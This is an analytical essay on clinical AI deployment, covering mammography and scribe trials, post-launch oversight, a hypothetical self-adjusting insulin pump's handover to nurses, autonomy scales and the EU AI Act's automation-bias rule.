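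HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. With about 53,000 women in each group, those rates amount to roughly 82 and 93 cancers. The difference of 11 could easily be due to chance, though AusDoc's headline presents it as a 12% cut. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether screening with AI was worse than standard reading by more than a set margin, and they found that it was not.

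This is still a strong result and the kind of evidence Sujan and colleagues wanted. The trial tested the software together with the radiologists and the rule for dividing the work, so the outcomes already include any harm from scores that may have misled some radiologists.

Most of the 44% reduction in screen reading follows from the rule for assigning readers. If a tenth of women score 10, the AI group needs 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, which is 45% fewer even if no one reads any faster. The 44% also leaves out the further tests and treatment that follow when screening finds more cancers, and the work of maintaining and monitoring the software. Total workload probably fell by less than 44%, but the reading saved is large enough that some net saving seems likely.

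With AI note-taking, the time saved on a task can differ even more from the change in total workload. These tools, often called ambient scribes, listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician must then check, correct and take responsibility for. Spending less time on the note is a real saving only if the checking is adequate. A doctor who signs drafts without reading them would save the most time, but someone else might later have to deal with the mistakes.

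Studies of these tools have mostly measured time. A randomised trial of two ambient scribes, published in *NEJM AI*, involved 238 physicians. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) criticises the trial for prioritising efficiency and for noting occasional inaccuracies without a systematic way to describe or resolve them. The paper also criticises a project with 20 clinicians and 8,527 consultations, which measured documentation time and burnout but not whether the notes were accurate or complete.

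The team making these criticisms was presenting its own way of monitoring AI, but the gap it identified is real. Without the error rate, nobody can tell whether notes are finished faster because they take less work or because clinicians check them less. A better trial would count all the time spent on the record, including later corrections by colleagues, and have independent reviewers compare a sample of notes with recordings of the consultations.

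### Time with patients

Sujan and colleagues asked whether nurses would spend the time freed by AI with their patients or be given more patients. The trials above were not designed to answer this. In an announcement of the full MASAI results, quoted by AJMC, a US healthcare publication, lead author Jessie Gommers said that AI could let radiologists focus on other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. This is a hope about how managers will use the time. Shorter waits would mean more patients seen, but not necessarily the longer time with each patient that the 2019 paper discussed.

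The evidence from intensive care, the 2019 paper's own example, so far consists of what staff expect from AI. In *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, Jalilian, Manafi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 staff in Los Angeles before their units had an AI scribe. Some hoped for more time at the bedside, while one worried that checking notes would make handovers longer.

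In the Polish study, a pause in screening freed appointments, and the centres used them to examine more people. AI did not free those appointments, and the choice was reasonable given the waiting list. But it suggests that a hospital under pressure will tend to use saved time to see more patients unless somebody decides otherwise. To test this, researchers would need to record time spent at the bedside and the number of patients per nurse before and after a hospital introduces AI.

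### Supervision after launch

A trial tests software for a limited period, but patients, equipment and working habits change afterwards, so somebody has to notice if the software's performance slips or clinicians start to rely on it differently. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing.

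The finding does not support the conclusion by Yesil, a doctor who writes about medical AI, that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". A paper about building and launching a tool may not describe what the hospital did later, so the omission is weak evidence that there was no oversight. Yesil also does not name the review, which makes the figure hard to check, and 12 studies are few. The finding is best taken as a sign that researchers seldom report on oversight, which is a problem for hospitals that want to copy what works.

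*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* cites a review of 35 frameworks for governing medical AI but describes real implementations as rare. It reports on one such implementation, in which the team monitors an AI agent built into electronic health records by combining live feedback from clinicians with technical checks, controlled experiments and cost tracking. At least one deployment therefore has the kind of continuing oversight that Yesil found missing.

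A busy service cannot realistically have clinicians check everything. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) draws on 350,000 conversations in which an AI coached people between therapy sessions. It argues that clinicians who had to review every message would lose concentration and make errors from fatigue, much as Bainbridge warned about people who monitor machines. But occasional unplanned checks are likely to miss important failures. The paper recommends asking how a service selects conversations for review and whether the findings lead to changes in the AI.

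### AI working alone

Sujan, Habli and colleagues predicted in 2019 that AI would work alongside clinical teams far more often than it would deliver a service by itself. The large trials fit that prediction, since a doctor still performs every colonoscopy and, in the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram. Exceptions already existed in 2019, such as IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018. This software checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image.

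Newer cases are harder to classify. The mental health coach talks to so many people that, its evaluators argue, clinicians could not approve each message. But it is used between sessions with a human therapist, so it provides only part of the service. In MASAI, the software's score determined which mammograms a second radiologist read, without a clinician's input. This mattered because only one radiologist checked the low-scoring mammograms for cancer.

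The forecast has therefore been reasonably accurate for whole services, but it is less useful for judging risk. An AI can belong to a clinical team and still take some actions that nobody on the team checks. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, accordingly classify each task by whether a person must approve the action in each case. They note that current systems can prepare orders ready to carry out, communicate with patients and start multistep tasks.

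In *Clinical AI agents*, a review of AI that plans and carries out tasks with other software, Ardic (2026) found mostly technical tests, prototypes and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care. The evidence on image-reading software was at about the same stage in 2019.

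## The infusion pump study and the recommendations for deployment

While writing the 2019 paper, Sujan, Habli and colleagues were also studying an imagined intensive care infusion pump that adjusts its own rate. Their example patient is a 68-year-old with type 2 diabetes and sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, who needs intravenous insulin. At present, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand before starting such an infusion, then reviews the patient's blood sugar and adjusts the rate following a written protocol. The imagined pump would check barcodes, start the infusion itself, measure blood sugar continuously and learn how much insulin the patient needs, all within preset limits.

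In their 2020 paper, Sujan and colleagues put this pump at level 5, the top of a scale they adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation. Level 0 means no automation, and level 2 is a present-day "smart" pump, which can check the drug and the patient's identity automatically. By the standards used for cars, the imagined pump is closer to level 3, because it has to call a nurse when it reaches its limits, while a level 5 car never needs a driver to take over.

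### The interviews and analyses

Between May and November 2019 the team interviewed 26 people: 4 former intensive care patients, 13 hospital staff, 5 technology developers and 4 regulators. Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*.

The project also analysed the work itself in three ways. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) maps how everyday tasks depend on one another, which shows where staff depart from the procedure and what those departures affect. The systematic human error reduction and prediction approach (SHERPA) identifies the mistakes people could make at each step of a task. A bow-tie analysis sets out the causes of a hazard on one side and its consequences on the other, which shows where barriers are missing.

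None of the people interviewed could have used such a pump, so the interviews are evidence of what they expect from it. All the patients and staff came from one hospital, whose intensive care unit has 16 beds. The published list of the 13 staff identifies only one doctor, a trainee anaesthetist, and three of the others managed business, IT or equipment. Much the same team did the study and the 2019 paper at the same time, and the study's main themes largely followed the team's own interview questions, so the study is not an independent test of the paper.

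*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Huotari, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 26 qualitative studies, also found that professionals discussed AI's effects on their roles and on communication. It, too, covers perceptions and not what happened to patients.

### When the pump should call for help

A member of the hospital's education staff described a difficult case for handover. In this example, the plan is to give 1 to 2 ml of insulin solution an hour, and the regime allows up to 4. The pump has reached 4 ml an hour, but after 15 minutes the patient's blood sugar is still 25 millimoles per litre, more than three times a healthy level. It is then unclear whether the pump should go up to 6, 8 or 12, or whether something is wrong.

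At 4 ml an hour, a pump delivers only 1 ml in 15 minutes, so it may be too early to see an effect. The insulin may also be leaking from a loose line, or something else may be raising the patient's blood sugar. The interviewee mentioned steroids, adrenaline, a newly started feed and other drugs made up in a sugar solution. Depending on the cause, the right response might be to wait, fix the line, change another drug's mixture or give more insulin. The pump has only its sensor readings and whatever staff have recorded, so it often couldn't determine the cause. Tripling the dose when the patient doesn't need more insulin could later cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar. The pump should therefore stay at its limit and alert staff.

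Sujan and colleagues divide the design of handover into when to hand over, to whom, with what information and how. In their example, the pump predicts that it will lose control of the patient's blood sugar, puts an alert on the electronic record, sounds an alarm and prompts the nurse to take over. The nurse can then see the reason for the alert, the doses given so far and the pump's forecast.

Timing is the hardest of the four. If the pump alerts the nurse as soon as it reaches 4 ml an hour, the nurse has time to look for a cause or fetch a doctor, but many of the alerts will be false alarms because the patient's blood sugar would have come down anyway. If the alert comes an hour later, it will nearly always be justified, but the patient will have spent that hour with very high blood sugar. The right compromise depends on how quickly delay does harm. Another 15 minutes with a blood sugar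 of 25 is unlikely to matter much, whereas a delay of a few minutes with noradrenaline, which keeps up blood pressure, can be fatal.

False alarms also make real ones less effective, because people who hear too many alarms respond more slowly or less often. This is known as alarm fatigue. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate that one intensive care professional can be exposed to more than 1,000 alarms in a shift. Over 12 hours, that would be about one every 43 seconds. A patient in intensive care can receive 6 to 12 infusions at once. If ten pumps each alerted staff early once every two hours, they would add 60 alarms to the shift. A setting that seems cautious for one pump could therefore make care less safe for a patient on several.

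Warning in stages could soften the trade-off. The pump could show a silent notice when it reaches 4 ml an hour and sound an alarm only if the patient's blood sugar has still not fallen after a further interval. Sujan and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for ranking alarms from industrial control rooms. They also propose an "uncertainty marker". If the pump is only 70% confident that the patient needs a different dosing scale, it makes the change and displays the marker. The marker adds no noise, but a nurse who overlooks it has in effect accepted the change.

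In the insulin case, the pump should probably alert the bedside nurse first, because the nurse can check the line and the feed. A doctor is needed if the patient requires more than the regime allows. The message should give the current rate, how long the pump has been at its limit, the recent sugar readings and what the pump will do next. It should also list the drugs the pump has on record, so the nurse can spot any that are missing. A sound can alert someone at the bedside, but a doctor elsewhere needs a phone message.

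The designers also have to decide what the pump should do if nobody answers. The imagined system can stop an infusion, but stopping insulin would let this patient's blood sugar climb further. It would be safer for the pump to stay at 4 ml an hour, keep measuring, reduce the rate if the blood sugar falls and call a second person after a few minutes. The best default depends on the drug. One nurse imagined a patient dying because the noradrenaline had stopped, and wondered whether a coroner would accept "the pump didn't tell me" as an answer.

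### What nurses do at the pump

An intensive care nurse thought that automatic adjustment would "probably only free up seconds", because she checks the pumps while assessing the patient. She also talks to the patient and sees how they look, and she sometimes learns more from this than from the numbers. Doing the task helps her build situation awareness, so automating it could remove a regular occasion to look at the patient. All four patients interviewed said they valued the nurses' company.

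This was one nurse's estimate, and it covered only changing the rate. Barcode scanning could save more time by replacing the 70 or so manual checks at the start. But smart pumps already do some of those checks, so hospitals may be able to get much of the saving without a pump that makes its own decisions. A unit could replace the lost visits with scheduled ones, but a nurse who has nothing to do at the bedside except watch would be doing the sort of monitoring that Bainbridge warned people do badly.

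Staff would have to supervise the pump as well as use it. Training for today's pumps covers how to load and program them. With the imagined pump, nurses would also have to recognise when it was making a bad decision or when the patient's condition had moved beyond what it could handle. One developer compared this to training someone to monitor a nuclear power plant. Some staff had already seen colleagues lose skills after earlier systems arrived, and a similar loss would make it harder to take over from the pump.

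The project also found that work-as-done, the way staff carry out a task in practice, conflicts with the written procedure. The procedure requires a prescription before anyone gives a drug. Nurses sometimes give the drug first and get the prescription afterwards, depending on how risky and urgent the drug is and whether a doctor is available. A pump that would not start without an electronic order would prevent this. Sujan and colleagues suggest letting the nurse override the pump, which would then remind the doctor to complete the order.

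Letting nurses override the prescription rule seems better than a rigid block, which could delay urgent treatment or lead staff to use a less visible workaround. But the rule is a safeguard, and the project did not measure how often patients benefit or are harmed when nurses bypass it. A hospital could limit the override to urgent, lower-risk drugs and review how often staff use it.

### A scale for actions instead of devices

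In November 2026 Liu and Liu proposed a five-level scale of clinical autonomy. At A0 the software informs, and at A1 it advises. At A2 it prepares an action that a person must approve. At A3 it acts within set bounds without needing approval for each case, and at A4 it manages care adaptively.

The pump scale gives the whole device one number, whereas Liu and Liu rate each action in the setting where it happens. Adjusting insulin up to 4 ml an hour would be A3. Proposing 6 ml and waiting for approval would be A2. Developing an individual protocol from the patient's responses looks like A4, although the preset limits make the rating debatable.

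Rating actions is more useful to a hospital, because the hospital can then let the pump act alone in one range and require approval in another. Liu and Liu suggest recording these permissions in an "automation scope of practice" and supporting them with a safety case based on evidence from where the pump is used. The hospital withdraws a permission if the conditions supporting it fail. For example, the nurse could take over all rate changes if a glucose sensor is faulty.

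Liu and Liu stress that more autonomy is optional, and that independent researchers still need to test whether people agree on the ratings. They require that approval at A2 be informed, but a rating cannot ensure this. If a busy nurse approves every proposal without reading it, an A2 action works much like an A3 action.

### What a hospital could do

The recommendations come mainly from three texts. The 2022 interview paper calls for attention to the whole clinical system, the lessons of older automation, patients' relationships with clinicians and a change in the culture of digital safety. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a 2021 white paper that Sujan led for the UK's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), first set out eight principles on situation awareness, workload, automation bias, explanation and trust, human–AI teaming, training, relationships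 and ethics. *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* (Habli, Sujan and Lawton, 2024) offers questions for clinicians to ask.

Habli and colleagues imagine a company offering to sell a hospital its software for detecting deteriorating patients. The software has good published results, regulatory approval and customers in other hospitals. They advise clinicians to ask, before the hospital buys it, how the AI can help staff do their work better, how anyone can be confident that its use is safe, and how clinicians and the AI can make decisions safely together. Existing systems already detect many deteriorating patients, but detection does not always lead to more treatment. If the delay comes after detection, a more accurate detector may not help.

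CIEHF tells buyers to request evidence that an AI will work with the people in their own setting. Its example is Google Health's software, which matched specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease in stored images. In clinics in Thailand, the software rejected many photographs for poor image quality, including some that human readers could interpret. Staff retook photographs, patients waited longer, and some got unnecessary referrals. A short trial in a few of those clinics would probably have revealed the problem before a wider launch.

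Under the workload principle, designers should assess whether an AI adds work as well as removing it. Under the teaming principle, they should build software that supports a shared understanding of the situation. In *Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence*, Sujan, Pool and Salmon (2022) treat handover from AI to staff as part of teaming and suggest developing a structured format for it.

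Habli and colleagues also question the habit of having a clinician approve whatever the AI produces. The clinician must either repeat much of the work by checking every case properly or give up some control. They discuss an alternative called "decision referral", in which the AI decides the cases it can handle with high certainty, without a second check, and leaves the rest to clinicians. The insulin pump works somewhat like this, since it acts alone up to its limit and then calls a nurse. The approach makes responsibilities clearer, but it concentrates difficult cases on clinicians and conflicts with the NHS guidance, cited in the same article, that a human must take the final decision.

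Staff need training in the basics of how the AI works and where it fails, opportunities to practise the skills it takes over, and protected time for both during working hours. CIEHF suggests simulation for skills that nurses would otherwise seldom use, such as complicated dose calculations. In 2020 Sujan and colleagues also raised the possibility of an AI nurse specialist trained to manage these systems. CIEHF warns that training should not substitute for good design.

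After launch, hospitals need to monitor how staff use the software as well as how it performs. Habli and colleagues warn that staff may start making diagnoses with a tool approved only for screening. Participants in the pump study suggested continuous monitoring, strict control of software versions and a role for manufacturers in investigating incidents. Detailed logs could help investigators, but staff will want to know in advance how the hospital would use the logs to judge their conduct.

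### How usable the advice is

The advice covers more of clinical work than a test of accuracy does, and much of it is easy to follow. But it gives a hospital few grounds for rejecting a product. Under the principle on situation awareness, designers should consider how AI can support awareness instead of eroding it. The principle includes no limit on erosion and no method for comparing a loss of awareness with a fall in dosing errors. The pump was never built, so the project has no outcome data from which to develop either.

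CIEHF responds that the white paper is meant to start a conversation, not to be a how-to guide. It also notes that even two intensive care units can differ, which is a fair reason not to impose one threshold everywhere. It does name ways to measure the effects. In the situation awareness global assessment technique, researchers freeze a simulation and question participants to test their understanding of the situation. The NASA Task Load Index asks people to rate their workload on six dimensions, including mental demand and frustration.

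A hospital could use these methods to test the new pump against its current one. Nurses could manage the insulin case in simulation with each pump, and the hospital could decide beforehand to reject the new one if nurses using it noticed the problem later or understood it less well. Simulation would not show what happens after months of routine use, so the hospital would have to repeat some measurements after launch. The principles don't explain how to do this, and many hospitals have no human factors specialist to work it out.

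The advice on automation bias is the least convincing part. The principles include explanation and training as remedies, but experiments on clinicians have given little reason to rely on either. A buyer would learn more from testing a particular screen with deliberately wrong outputs than from a promise that the AI's outputs come with explanations.

### The European rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, deals directly with automation bias. It requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, and override or stop the system. A pump that sets its own insulin dose would very probably count as high-risk.

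The requirement does not apply yet. Amendments postponing the rules for high-risk systems were in force by 29 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules will apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*; the previous date was 2 August 2027. The law firm Cooley lists medical devices among those products. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including software for emergency triage, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027.

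Article 14 gives human factors work a legal basis, but awareness of over-reliance is a low standard, since a mild warning did not reduce it in the mammography experiments. The article sets no limit on how often clinicians may follow wrong advice and prescribes no test to measure how often they do. It would not apply directly to a hospital in England, but a manufacturer selling the same pump in the EU would have to comply there.
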